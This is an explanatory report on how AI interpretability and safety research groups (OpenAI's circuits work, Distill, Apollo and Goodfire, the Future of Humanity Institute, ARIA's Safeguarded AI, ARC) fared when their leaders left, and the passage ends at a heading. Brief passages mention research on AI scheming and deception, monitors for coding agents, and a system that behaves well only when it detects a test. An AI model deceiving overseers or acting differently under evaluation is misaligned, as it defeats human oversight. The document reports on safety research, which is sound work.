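In 2020 Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI were studying vision networks one neuron at a time. They looked for what each artificial neuron responds to, such as a curve or a wheel, and then used the parameters connecting the neurons to see how later ones depend on earlier ones. A neuron that responds to cars, for example, might get strong input from neurons that detect windows at the top of a picture and wheels at the bottom. A circuit is a small group of neurons like these, together with their connections.

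This research involves looking at many images, and in April 2020 OpenAI released a tool for it called Microscope (InfoQ, 2020). It was an online collection of images for every significant layer and neuron in eight vision networks. Visitors could pick a neuron and see which photographs activated it most, without running the network. OpenAI, in *Microscope*, called the eight networks "model organisms" because researchers studied them repeatedly, much as biologists study fruit flies.

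Olah left with the group that founded Anthropic in early 2021. The programme doesn't seem to have been failing. A few months later, Distill published a paper on multimodal neurons, which respond to the same idea in a photograph, a drawing or a written word. Olah is the last of its eight listed authors. Like the Superalignment papers of June 2024, it probably reports work done mostly before its lead left.

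At Anthropic the programme turned from vision to language models, and its papers appear in a series called Transformer Circuits, after the type of network that language models use. The main obstacle was that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a list of neurons isn't a list of concepts. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers built a toy network to show how this could come about:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

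Suppose x is a list of five inputs, most of them zero. The matrix W compresses the five into two numbers, and its transpose Wᵀ expands those two into five. The network then adds a small correction b, and ReLU sets anything negative to zero. Training pushes the output x̂ to match x. Two numbers are too few for each input to have its own, but if the inputs are rarely active together, the network can store all five as overlapping directions and use ReLU to remove much of the interference. The researchers call this superposition.

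Their next step was a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activity in one layer of a network as a combination of a few entries from a much larger dictionary. Ideally, each entry stands for a single concept. Shan Carter, who had founded Distill with Olah and co-written the multimodal neurons paper, also co-wrote Anthropic's 2023 paper on this method, as did Amanda Askell, another former OpenAI researcher. Anthropic's researchers have since used related dictionaries to trace the steps between a prompt and a model's answer. Olah was still closely involved with the subject in 2026, when Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues thanked him in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* for a long written correspondence about how the parts of a network interact.

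It is unclear how long OpenAI maintained Microscope after he left. Even with good upkeep it would have become less useful, since most of the field also moved from vision to language.

By May 2023 OpenAI was publishing a different kind of interpretability research. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes using GPT-4 to write and score explanations of what the neurons in GPT-2, a much older model, respond to. OpenAI released the results for every neuron in GPT-2 and warned that the explanations were imperfect. The aim was similar to Microscope's, to cover a whole network and make the results freely available, but software now examined the neurons instead of people.

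In 2024, OpenAI's Superalignment team applied a sparse autoencoder with 16 million dictionary entries to GPT-4. Bushnaq and colleagues report that replacing one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction left the model performing no better than GPT-4 had after about a tenth of its training. Interpretability research continued at OpenAI under other people and with other methods, while the circuits programme moved to Anthropic. Not all of OpenAI's early interpretability researchers went there. Goodfire says its team includes founding members of OpenAI's interpretability effort.

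### Distill

Distill published machine-learning articles with interactive diagrams, including OpenAI's circuits work. When Distill launched, Y Combinator described Olah and Carter, both then at Google Brain, as the key people behind its vision and execution.

By August 2018, Distill had published only 12 papers but had attracted more than a million readers, and other researchers had cited each paper 23 times on average (Distill, 2018). The difficulty was the editors' workload. Few researchers know how to design a good interactive diagram, so the editors taught them, which could take 20 to 80 hours for one article. The editors were unpaid volunteers who also had research jobs. If all 12 papers had needed that much help, the total would have been 240 to 960 hours, which one full-time salaried editor could have worked in six to 24 weeks.

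Distill's editors wrote in 2018 that they were severely over capacity, that some authors had suffered slow and indecisive reviews as a result, and that a larger team would make the journal more robust. They recruited one new editor, Arvind Satyanarayan, as a first step. But they also wanted anyone who joined to be deeply committed to the journal's unusual values, and few people had both the scientific and the design skills.

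In July 2021 Distill's editors announced a one-year hiatus, which has since become indefinite. Several volunteers had burned out, and the editors' statement, Distill (2021), gives two main reasons. The first is that their goals conflicted. An editor might spend weeks helping an author and then have to decide whether to reject the article. The editors also wanted to publish their own work in Distill, which made the journal look less independent. The second is that their standards were too high to meet. Editors had often spent 50 hours or more on each of the early articles, about as much work as writing a short one themselves, and still felt they were falling short.

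By then, Distill's founders had also stopped believing in the journal's purpose. They had started it because they thought researchers would make more explanations and interactive articles if a proper journal gave them academic credit. After four years, they thought that open-minded institutions would credit good work wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones would not credit it even in Distill. They had come to think the main obstacle was that authors lacked time and design skill.

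The editors' burnout seems to have begun with overwork, not a loss of faith in the project. In 2018 they were already overloaded but still planning to expand into other disciplines. Each problem may later have made the other worse.

No successor took over because the editors considered looking for one and decided against it. They felt "protective of Distill's vision and quirkiness" and preferred to preserve the journal as it was rather than dilute it with weaker editing. They also worried that Distill's existence was discouraging other people from starting something better. A new team would have faced the same conflict between helping authors and judging them, unless it turned Distill into a different sort of journal, which the editors wanted to avoid.

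Distill stopped because its founders were tired, no longer convinced by the project, and unwilling to let someone else run it, not because its lead left, as happened at OpenAI. They made the article template free for anyone to use and recommended that authors publish on their own websites. Anthropic does this with the Transformer Circuits papers, which look much like Distill articles. The style is still in use, but without the journal, authors elsewhere can no longer get 50 hours of free help with it.

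### Parameter decomposition, before and after the move

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of deception, opened in mid-2023. In an early hiring post, it named Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun as the leaders of its interpretability work, with advice from Lee Sharkey, a co-founder and the chief strategy officer. Sharkey had previously worked on sparse autoencoders at another company, Conjecture, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey* page.

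Sharkey had become dissatisfied with sparse autoencoders. With a larger dictionary, for instance, the method tends to split one concept into several finer ones, with no natural stopping point. He told Daniel Filan (2025) in episode 41 of the AXRP podcast that the new method combined his thinking about these problems with separate theoretical work by Bushnaq. It breaks up the network's parameters instead of its activity, because the activity is only the result of the computation.

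*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The parameters that store this fact may be scattered over many neurons and several layers. Changing them changes the network's answer when it uses the fact, but the rest of the time they should make no difference and could be deleted. Parameter decomposition looks for components that behave this way.

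If θ is the list of all the network's parameters, the method looks for pieces P₁ to P_C, each a list of the same length, such that

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Many sets of pieces add up to θ, so the method imposes two further conditions: the network should need as few pieces as possible for any one input, and each piece should be simple. Without the second condition, the method could return the whole network as a single, uninformative piece.

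When the paper came out in January 2025, the method worked only on toy networks. One of them used 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions, and the method found a piece for each function, although some pieces also computed part of a second function. The method needed a lot of careful tuning. It also took a lot of memory and compute, because each piece had as many parameters as the whole network. Splitting a network of 67 million parameters into 10,000 pieces would mean storing 670 billion numbers.

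*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the pieces much smaller. Each piece now belonged to a single parameter matrix and was one column of numbers multiplied by one row. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has about 2.4 million entries, but each piece of it takes only 3,840 numbers to describe.

They also changed how the method decides whether a piece matters. A second network gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for the input in question. The method then weakens the piece at random, multiplying it by

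m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 stays at full strength, while a piece with g = 0 may end up anywhere between full strength and nothing. If the network's output barely changes however the random numbers fall, the pieces with low importance really were idle.

Random weakening can miss the worst cases. Suppose two pieces push the answer in opposite directions. Deleting both does no harm, so they seem unnecessary, but deleting either one alone changes the answer. The April 2026 paper by Bushnaq and colleagues therefore adds an adversary that searches for the values of r that do the most damage.

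| | January 2025 | June 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the researchers did the work | Apollo | Mostly at Apollo, though they published it from Goodfire | Goodfire, with MATS and independent researchers |
| Networks they took apart | Toy networks | Slightly larger toy networks | A language model with 67 million parameters |
| Size of each piece | As long as the whole network | One column times one row | One column times one row |
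| Test of whether a piece matters | An estimate from gradients | Random weakening | Random and adversarial weakening |

The 2026 method found about 10,000 working pieces in the language model, which used about 205 of them (2%) at each position in a text. The researchers could also edit the model by hand, rewriting the part involved in predicting emotions.

The method still needs much work. The reassembled model predicted text almost as well as the original when every piece was active, but with only the pieces that mattered for each input, it did about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. The adversary could also wreck the output given enough attempts, though Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to withstand every attack. The model had only 67 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have.

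Bushnaq and Braun did most of their work on the June 2025 paper at Apollo, so the largest reduction in compute came before the move to Goodfire. Only the April 2026 paper is mainly Goodfire's work. The table therefore doesn't prove that the move sped up the research, but the three papers do show that changing employers caused no long break.

### What moved and what stayed behind

Published methods and code helped both research programmes, but Distill also gave away its template, and the journal still stopped. It lacked people who wanted to continue it and an employer to pay them.

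According to their January 2025 paper on parameter decomposition, Sharkey first had the idea of splitting up the parameters, Bushnaq developed a better way to keep the number of active pieces small, and Braun ran most of the experiments. All three went to Goodfire, so the company didn't have to reconstruct their judgement from a paper. The other two authors, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, didn't co-author the later papers, though Heimersheim discussed the technical details of the 2026 one with the team.

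Olah's case is loosely similar. He left in a large group with enough funding to train its own language models, but many people who had not worked on vision circuits at OpenAI also contributed to the Transformer Circuits papers.

Goodfire's money will probably matter more from now on. The company announced $150 million of new investment in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, but that was only two months before the language-model paper, too late to have paid for most of it. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that scaling the method to large models takes vast amounts of computing power. They propose a version that needs less because it recovers only the pieces a network uses for a chosen task, such as writing the code that styles web pages. Even so, a company whose whole business is interpretability has a stronger reason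 to pay for this work than one that mainly sells evaluations.

Apollo lost a co-founder and both of the people who had led its interpretability work, so the most likely successors left with him. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024), published six months before Sharkey appeared on AXRP as a Goodfire researcher, still listed interpretability among Apollo's research areas. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a focus on scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing aims of their own), monitors for coding agents, and governance.

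The dates don't show whether the three left before or after Apollo narrowed its work. Apollo may have given up interpretability because nobody was left to lead it. But in December 2024 it already called itself an evaluation organization and planned to expand its evaluation work, so the three may have left because they expected more support at a company devoted to interpretability. If so, the loss to Apollo was smaller than it looks, since it kept the work it cared about most and can still read what Goodfire publishes.

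OpenAI had a stronger reason to mind losing the person who had led its first interpretability programme. It later wanted to do more interpretability research, and did so without him while he built up a group at a direct competitor.

Goodfire would probably lose less than Apollo did if its leads left. Five of the 2026 paper's eight authors were new to the series, and one of them, Oliver Clive-Griffin, designed the current version of the network that scores each piece's importance. The paper also includes a recipe for tuning the method, a task that in January 2025 depended largely on experience. But Sharkey still managed the project, and he and Bushnaq came up with many of its main ideas.

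## The Future of Humanity Institute and its founding director

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. But the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, had frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and many of the institute's researchers left before it closed.

*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) gives the fullest account. Anders Sandberg worked at the institute from January 2006 until it closed, and he warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. For *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), the journalist Tom Ough interviewed Bostrom and several of his former colleagues, some of whom were more critical of the director.

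### The institute's AI work

James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, funded the institute's first three years. Bostrom had only three salaried researchers at that stage, and they worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. In 2009 he began a book about threats to humanity's survival. Its chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. Meanwhile, FHI hired its first two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey.

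The book brought in money, and staff could now set up their own groups with considerable autonomy. Armstrong worked with MIRI on systems that accept correction. He, Bostrom and Carl Shulman also modelled a race between AI projects in which a winner-takes-all prize pushes teams to rush. Eric Drexler, an engineer, argued in 2019 that people could get much of the benefit of superintelligence from a collection of AI services instead of a single system with its own goals. Owain Evans and two junior colleagues wrote a test of whether language models answer truthfully, which Ough says major developers still use. In 2017 Allan Dafoe launched an AI governance programme, which became FHI's largest team.

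Just before the pandemic the institute had about 40 staff, and people other than Bostrom led much of its AI work. The staff didn't need him every day. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations jobs there, told Ough that she had knocked on his office door only seven or eight times in five years. FHI needed him much more for its dealings with the university, but by all accounts he spent little time on those.

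### How the freeze worked

Under a hiring freeze, a research group gets smaller every year even if nobody is dismissed. People leave because their contracts end or they find better jobs, and the group can't replace them.

FHI was unusually exposed to a halt in hiring. According to Sandberg, it deliberately offered contracts of only two or three years, because the university made it practically impossible to fire anyone. This let the institute take chances on unusual people. It offered extensions to perhaps 30% of these hires, which worked well as long as it could replace the rest.

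To see how quickly a freeze takes effect, suppose 40 people are all on their first three-year contracts, and a third of the contracts end each year. About 13 end in the first year. If the institute extends 30% of those, four people stay and nine leave. Normally it would hire nine replacements and stay at 40, but in a freeze it starts the second year with 31.

The second column below shows a milder case, in which the institute extends every contract but 15% of the staff resign each year. Both columns use illustrative numbers, not FHI's actual ones.

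| Years since the freeze began | Staff if 30% of contracts are extended | Staff if all contracts are extended but 15% resign each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 31 | 34 |
| 2 | 21 | 29 |
| 3 | 12 | 25 |

Even in the gentler case, more than a third of the staff would be gone after three years. The actual decline was uneven. The faculty occasionally negotiated exceptions to the freeze, and several senior researchers who had been there much longer than three years stayed to the end. Ough reports that by June 2022 FHI's staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level. Some of that fall came from the governance team leaving as a group in 2021 rather than from turnover under the freeze.

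A freeze also removes a group's possible successors. FHI's Research Scholars Programme gave promising young researchers two years at the institute, so without new admissions it would be empty after two years. Sandberg writes that FHI eventually lost lead researchers and, especially, junior ones because of the freeze. The institute then depended more on those who remained. When Singh left in 2022, after weeks in which she sometimes worked 22 hours a day, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

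More money could not have solved this. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million in 2018, but much of it remained unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring even before it stopped hiring altogether.

### Oxford's side

The university has said very little. The student newspaper Cherwell reported in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* that a spokesperson called closing FHI a difficult decision and said the institute had made an important contribution. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI.

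Most of the evidence for the faculty's side therefore comes from people who worked at FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped run the institute in its early years, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Some offences were trivial, such as using Gmail instead of Outlook and travelling without risk assessments. Ough adds in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that FHI once forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a guest, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges.

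The mismatch in size was more serious. FHI had become larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff weren't philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. In a personal comment reproduced in the forum thread *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, Sandberg compared Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that "grew too big for its hole". A philosophy faculty could reasonably ask why it should have to administer such an organization.

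FHI's staff also had complaints. One administrator counted 308 emails between the university's approval of a small grant and the day FHI could spend it. Every former employee Ough asked about the hiring and fundraising freezes believed the university meant to throttle the institute. FHI's closing statement, which 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* quotes, blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. The staff had lost their jobs or watched colleagues lose theirs, and none of them could see the faculty's own discussions, so their accounts are more reliable on the effects of the freezes than on the faculty's reasons for them.

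Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with entirely new staff. The lab may well be easier to run than FHI was. But Oxford was evidently still interested in philosophical work on AI, so the closure is weak evidence about the value of FHI's research agendas.

### How far the director explains the closure

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021 with a letter to Bostrom that he shared with colleagues. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff, and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness was a good quality in a philosopher but not in the head of an institute with difficult politics to manage.

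Cotton-Barratt wrote the letter nearly three years before the closure, hoping it would help FHI improve. Bostrom thought it well-meaning but unwise. Somebody passed it to the faculty, and he estimated that this set FHI back administratively by about a year.

The clearest sign of dependence on Bostrom came in 2023. That January he published an apology for a 1996 email in which he had written that Black people were less intelligent than white people. A critic had found the email and was about to publish it. The university suspended Bostrom during its investigation and barred him from contacting his colleagues. His staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but one of them told Ough that the university would not discuss it with them because that was a matter for the director. In August the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was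 sincere, and he returned to work.

For months, FHI had nobody who could negotiate for it, although several senior researchers were still there. A recognised deputy might have prevented this. But the university also chose to speak only to Bostrom, whom it had suspended, so he wasn't solely responsible for the gap.

The freeze began more than two years before the email came to light, so the email can't have caused it. The email may have made the final decision easier, since the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts only a few months after Bostrom came back. He asked whether the email had played a part, and says the university told him it had not.

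### How far the host explains it

FHI was part of a faculty, not a separate organization with its own payroll, so the faculty could end the institute by blocking recruitment and declining to renew contracts, without dismissing its director. Sandberg recalls that by 2022 FHI could no longer even update its own website.

Looking for a way out, senior staff discussed giving the management to a chief executive while Bostrom kept charge of the research. They also considered joining an Oxford college, moving to the Faculty of Physics, or leaving the university. None of this happened. Staff suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the move to Physics, but were themselves reluctant to give up the Oxford name. Bostrom later told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

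Appointing a chief executive was the only one of these plans that would have reduced FHI's dependence on Bostrom. It might have improved relations with the faculty, but FHI would still have needed permission to hire. As an independent charity under Bostrom, FHI might have remained badly managed, but it could have spent its money on staff. Oxford therefore contributed more to the closure than Bostrom did.

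The Global Priorities Institute complicates this conclusion, because it also studied very large questions about the future, belonged to the same faculty, and was still open when FHI closed. However, Ough calls it less zany than FHI and easier for academics to recognise as scholarship, so it may have needed less diplomacy. The comparison suggests that FHI could have lasted longer in Oxford if it had been smaller or more conventional, or if somebody with authority had spent much more time on relations with the faculty.

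A different director might have done that. Bostrom held the post for nearly 19 years, far longer than a fixed term would have allowed, and FHI never changed directors, so the idea was never tested. It is even harder to judge how much FHI's research depended on him. His staff contributed to an influential 2023 paper on assessing AI systems for consciousness. He was suspended that year, but much of the work was probably done before his suspension.

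### Sandberg's advice for another institute

Sandberg thinks FHI's greatest strength was patience. Its researchers wrote about subjects before they were fashionable and worked on them long enough to build a field. He concludes that long-term funding with few conditions is worth more than a large sum. He also values the mixture of disciplines and the administrators, the best of whom joined research discussions and sometimes helped write papers.

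He admits that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to form a stable relationship with its faculty. He also says it misjudged how other parts of the university would read its messages, and needed friendly people who could translate between the two. As it grew, he says, it kept its informal habits for too long. These admissions are more credible because he also blames the faculty for the institute's "gradual suffocation".

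He advises anyone starting another FHI to choose the important topics first and let the rest of the organization follow from them. He also recommends finding exceptional people, tolerating eccentrics, holding few planning meetings and protecting researchers from bureaucracy. He quotes an unnamed colleague who doubts that an ordinary manager could reproduce the institute by copying its structure, because it depended on rare people and a particular culture.

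Some of this advice conflicts. FHI protected its researchers from the university so well that few of them had reason to get to know the people who controlled their jobs. The short contracts that Sandberg recommends also gave the faculty an easy way to close the institute. Both practices are much safer in an organization that does its own hiring.

FHI's staff anticipated some of the dangers to the institute. In 2019 they listed threats to it in a shared document and voted on them. Many people suggested some version of administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze. Another entry warned that too much of FHI's research ended up in private documents where few people would read it. That entry got ten votes, and the highest score was 15. As far as one participant could tell, the list also ended up in a private document that few people read.

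### The AI work that had already left

The governance team left Oxford in 2021, before the institute closed, to escape the faculty's restrictions. It became an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg described GovAI in 2024 as one of the leading institutions in its field, and Ough listed it in 2025 among the organizations shaping how society manages AI.

GovAI is the closest test of how leaving the university might have helped the rest of FHI. It had been part of the same institute, under the same rules, and it did well once it could make its own appointments. The test is imperfect because GovAI also changed leaders. Dafoe had built the team and its research agenda himself, so it didn't need Bostrom to lead it after the move.

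Two smaller projects were also based elsewhere. For her 2017 survey, Katja Grace asked AI researchers when they expected machines to match human abilities. AI Impacts, a project she started with Evans and others, published a follow-up in 2022, and another round followed in 2023. Sandberg and the late Peter Eckersley, a research associate at FHI, started the AI Objectives Institute while putting off work on a joint paper.

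Most of FHI's technical alignment researchers left individually. Jan Leike went on to OpenAI and then Anthropic, and Armstrong co-founded a company trying to build safer AI. After the closure, Toby Ord and Fin Moorhouse joined Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI and is based in Oxford but has no link to the university. The researchers therefore kept working, and on many of the same questions, but no longer in one office. FHI never used the unspent part of the £13.3 million to hire the researchers it had planned to.

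## Three handovers that were carried out

The Future of Humanity Institute closed without ever changing its director, but three other groups changed leads and carried on. A British funding agency planned its handover, the founder of the Alignment Research Center took a government job, and the founder of the AI Objectives Institute died suddenly. These groups are included here because their work continued, so they aren't evidence of how often handovers succeed, but they do show what each successor had to work with.

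### Fixed terms at ARIA

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that pays for ambitious research. Each programme director chooses a goal, funds outside teams to pursue it, and redirects or drops projects. Directors usually serve three years and may get a two-year extension.

ARIA took this model from the American defence research agency, DARPA. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that a deadline pushes directors to attempt more and to cut projects that aren't working. Regular turnover also brings in people with new ideas and contacts, and departing directors return to their own fields with more experience. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, who served a fixed term at DARPA, says the time limit "forces you to be decisive".

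ARIA says it designs its programmes to outlive their founders, and it doesn't accept that progress comes from continuity. Most organizations would rather keep a leader until the project ends, so that someone remembers why it began. Changing leaders is easier for a funder than for a laboratory, because the researchers ARIA funds work in their own teams and keep their contracts and tacit knowledge when a director leaves. ARIA was also recruiting its next directors when it published these arguments, so it had little reason to discuss the drawbacks.

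David Dalrymple, a software engineer usually known as davidad, directed ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme for almost three years. By the end of April 2026 he had handed it over to Nora Ammann and become its technical adviser. Ammann had been the programme's technical specialist since before it began, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says she had effectively been running it alongside him. ARIA did not change the contracts, funding or objectives for the programme's main technical work, and it set out to hire a new technical specialist.

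An extension of his fixed term could have kept davidad in charge until the programme's planned end in late 2027, and ARIA describes the move as his decision. But the three-year limit was known from the start, so everyone had a reason to think early about his successor.

Preparing a successor also took a leader away from another organization. Nora Ammann had co-founded PIBBSS, a research organization now called Principles of Intelligence, and had led it since 2021. She gave up the directorship to work under davidad, and wrote that she hadn't considered leaving until he encouraged her to apply. Lucas Teixeira and Dusan Nesic took over PIBBSS, and Ammann joined its board.

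### The change of course before the handover

Safeguarded AI had dropped a large part of its original plan before it changed directors. Under that plan, published in early 2024, a "gatekeeper" would let powerful AI systems take only actions that came with a mathematical guarantee of safety.

Suppose an AI system proposes a schedule for a country's power stations. Engineers first need a mathematical model of the grid, then a precise statement of what they will accept, such as a limit on the probability of a blackout. The AI must also supply a certificate, which is evidence that its schedule stays within that limit. The guarantee is only as good as the model and the limit, so people still have to examine both carefully.

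Certificates are useful because they can be much easier to check than to find. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number, rather like energy, to every state of a system. If the number keeps falling until the system reaches the state its operators want, the system is stable. It may be impossible to write such a function by hand for a neural network that controls a power grid, but an AI could search for one and a small, trusted program could check the result.

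The programme originally had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. For the machine learning part, ARIA planned to fund a dedicated team to develop AI systems that could use the tools. It cancelled the competition for that funding in November 2025, shortly before the deadline to apply.

Davidad explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The last four or five leading models had each been more capable than he expected, so he thought the big AI companies would soon develop many of the capabilities he had planned to fund. He told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably not choose any of the applicants. The technology officer asked what would happen if they stopped the process right away, which hadn't occurred to davidad. They called the chief executive at the time, who immediately agreed to stop it.

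ARIA moved the £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, into the mathematical tools. *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan Ammann published in May 2026, says the programme also changed direction because international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems such as power grids, and made cybersecurity the main focus. The teams from the first round could finish their projects.

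The programme therefore continued, but part of davidad's agenda ended. That decision, which separates the 2024 and 2026 plans, was made under davidad, not under Ammann, the new director. He was still in charge in November 2025, and he gave his reasons about five months before ARIA wrote about his departure. Losing one of the programme's three original parts may have made him readier to hand it over. Ammann had helped to make the decision, so she didn't have to work out from old documents why the money had moved.

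### What Safeguarded AI does now

The programme is building a free, open-source set of tools that would let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove that it is correct. AI systems now write code much faster than people can check it. A proof covers every case within its assumptions, including those nobody thought to test.

Some of the funded researchers are looking for a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes and chance. Others are designing a database where many agents can work on proofs at once, and which accepts a new theorem only with a valid proof. Other projects are meant to help people write and audit the specifications, because even a perfect proof is useless if the requirement is wrong. Ammann also wants research on who should decide which risks are acceptable.

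Most of the applications will be in cybersecurity at first. Fisher led HACMS, a DARPA programme that set a precedent by using formally verified software on real vehicles, including a helicopter. The verified parts withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Writing the proofs took so much labour that it was rarely practical for large systems, and ARIA hopes AI will change that. In its 2026 funding call, ARIA sought some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

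By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for tools but still had some left for applications. Ammann lists the tools' documentation, governance and maintenance after 2027 as open questions. The programme has changed directors successfully, but it will soon need people outside ARIA to take over what it has built.

### The Alignment Research Center without Christiano

Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI's alignment research to found the Alignment Research Center (ARC), became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The US Department of Commerce announced the appointment on 16 April, the day FHI closed (Akin Gump, *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute*, 2024). It said he would design and conduct tests of the most advanced AI models, especially for abilities that could threaten national security. A researcher can get such an offer whether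 or not their own project is going well, so his departure is weak evidence of trouble at ARC.

Jacob Hilton took over as ARC's executive director. According to MATS's *Jacob Hilton* page, he has a doctorate in set theory and had worked at OpenAI on interpretability and on training models with human feedback. He could therefore judge ARC's mathematics himself as well as run the organization.

Under Christiano, ARC was known for work on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report honestly what it knows when people can't check. It also tried to formalize a kind of reasoning that mathematicians use before they have a proof. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates this reasoning with the digits of π. We can treat them as random and guess that a tenth of them are 0, then revise the guess if someone points out a pattern.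 A separate ARC project, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities, became the independent organization METR.

The theoretical research now aims to predict how often a neural network will do something disastrous, without waiting for it to happen. Running the network on random inputs and counting the disasters works only if disasters are common enough to show up. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million, all three hold together for only one input in 10¹⁸. Someone who understood the network well enough to know about the conditions could measure how often each one holds, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

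A real network is too complicated for a person to describe this way. ARC wants an algorithm to do this instead, using an explanation that might be as long as the network's list of parameters and no easier for people to read.

In 2025 ARC adopted a more specific goal, the matching sampling principle. If an experimenter averages a network's output over N random inputs, the expected squared error is V/N, where V is the variance of the outputs. ARC conjectures that, for every type of network, some algorithm can work from the network's structure in about the same time and do at least as well:

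expected (estimate − true average)² ≤ V/N

The algorithm may use a short explanation of the network as a hint. ARC requires the algorithm's estimates to be good on average across many randomly chosen questions about the same network, which prevents the hint from just containing the answer.

The algorithm must also never assume that inputs it hasn't examined will behave like those it has. If a network returns 1 on a hundred random inputs, an ordinary statistician concludes that it nearly always returns 1. ARC's algorithm must find a reason in the network's structure before concluding this. That requirement seems perverse for most purposes, but it makes sense for a system that might behave well whenever it detects signs of a test.

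### ARC's results in 2025 and 2026

An ARC researcher who first worked there as an intern in 2022 wrote in ARC's *Competing with sampling* that progress in 2025 was the fastest he had seen. He had been there under Christiano, so he could compare the two periods. But he was also using the post to recruit colleagues, and the results weren't yet ready for publication.

Some of them have since come out. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a 2026 paper on simple layered networks with random parameters. The method starts with summary statistics of the inputs, such as their averages and correlations, and calculates how each layer changes them. This produces an estimate of the network's average output without running the network. For wide networks, the method was more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice. ARC released the code and has since started a public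 contest to improve the algorithms, so people outside the organization can learn the work by doing it.

ARC needs the method to work on trained networks, because a random network has learned nothing that could be hidden. ARC has far fewer results for these. In 2025 it had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the layer after it is trained.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by ARC researcher Mike Winer, describes gaps in ARC's work. ARC plans to handle trained networks by watching the training and recording each new piece of structure as it appears. But Winer says ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC has mostly put off a plan to detect when a model gets good results for the wrong reasons. Winer thinks the most neglected question is what behaviour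 ARC's tools should eventually reward.

The agenda narrowed while Christiano was away, though the researchers who narrowed it think this is why they made progress. Until 2025 they had no agreed standard for whether an estimate was good enough, but they can now compare it with sampling.

It is hard to say how much ARC still depended on Christiano. The method in the 2026 paper first appeared in an appendix to *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which he wrote with two ARC colleagues in 2022. A successor might find such an appendix useful, but Christiano also took part in the new research, and ARC lists him among the collaborators on the random-network work, which came out before he returned. ARC evidently didn't need him to run it every day, but it is unclear whether it could have done as well without his ideas.

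Christiano returned as executive director in 2026, and Hilton stayed as vice president of research. Christiano's announcement, *Returning to ARC*, presents the move as a bet on the research rather than a rescue. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

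ARC's team page still lists only five full-time researchers, including Christiano and Hilton. Christiano also advises the US government one day a week and serves on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. To protect his time, ARC is hiring a chief of staff to handle recruitment, as well as the fundraising, communication and project management that would otherwise fall to him. This should make ARC's administration less dependent on its founder, but the chief of staff won't direct the research. Hilton is best prepared to lead it if Christiano leaves again.

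### The AI Objectives Institute after Eckersley's death

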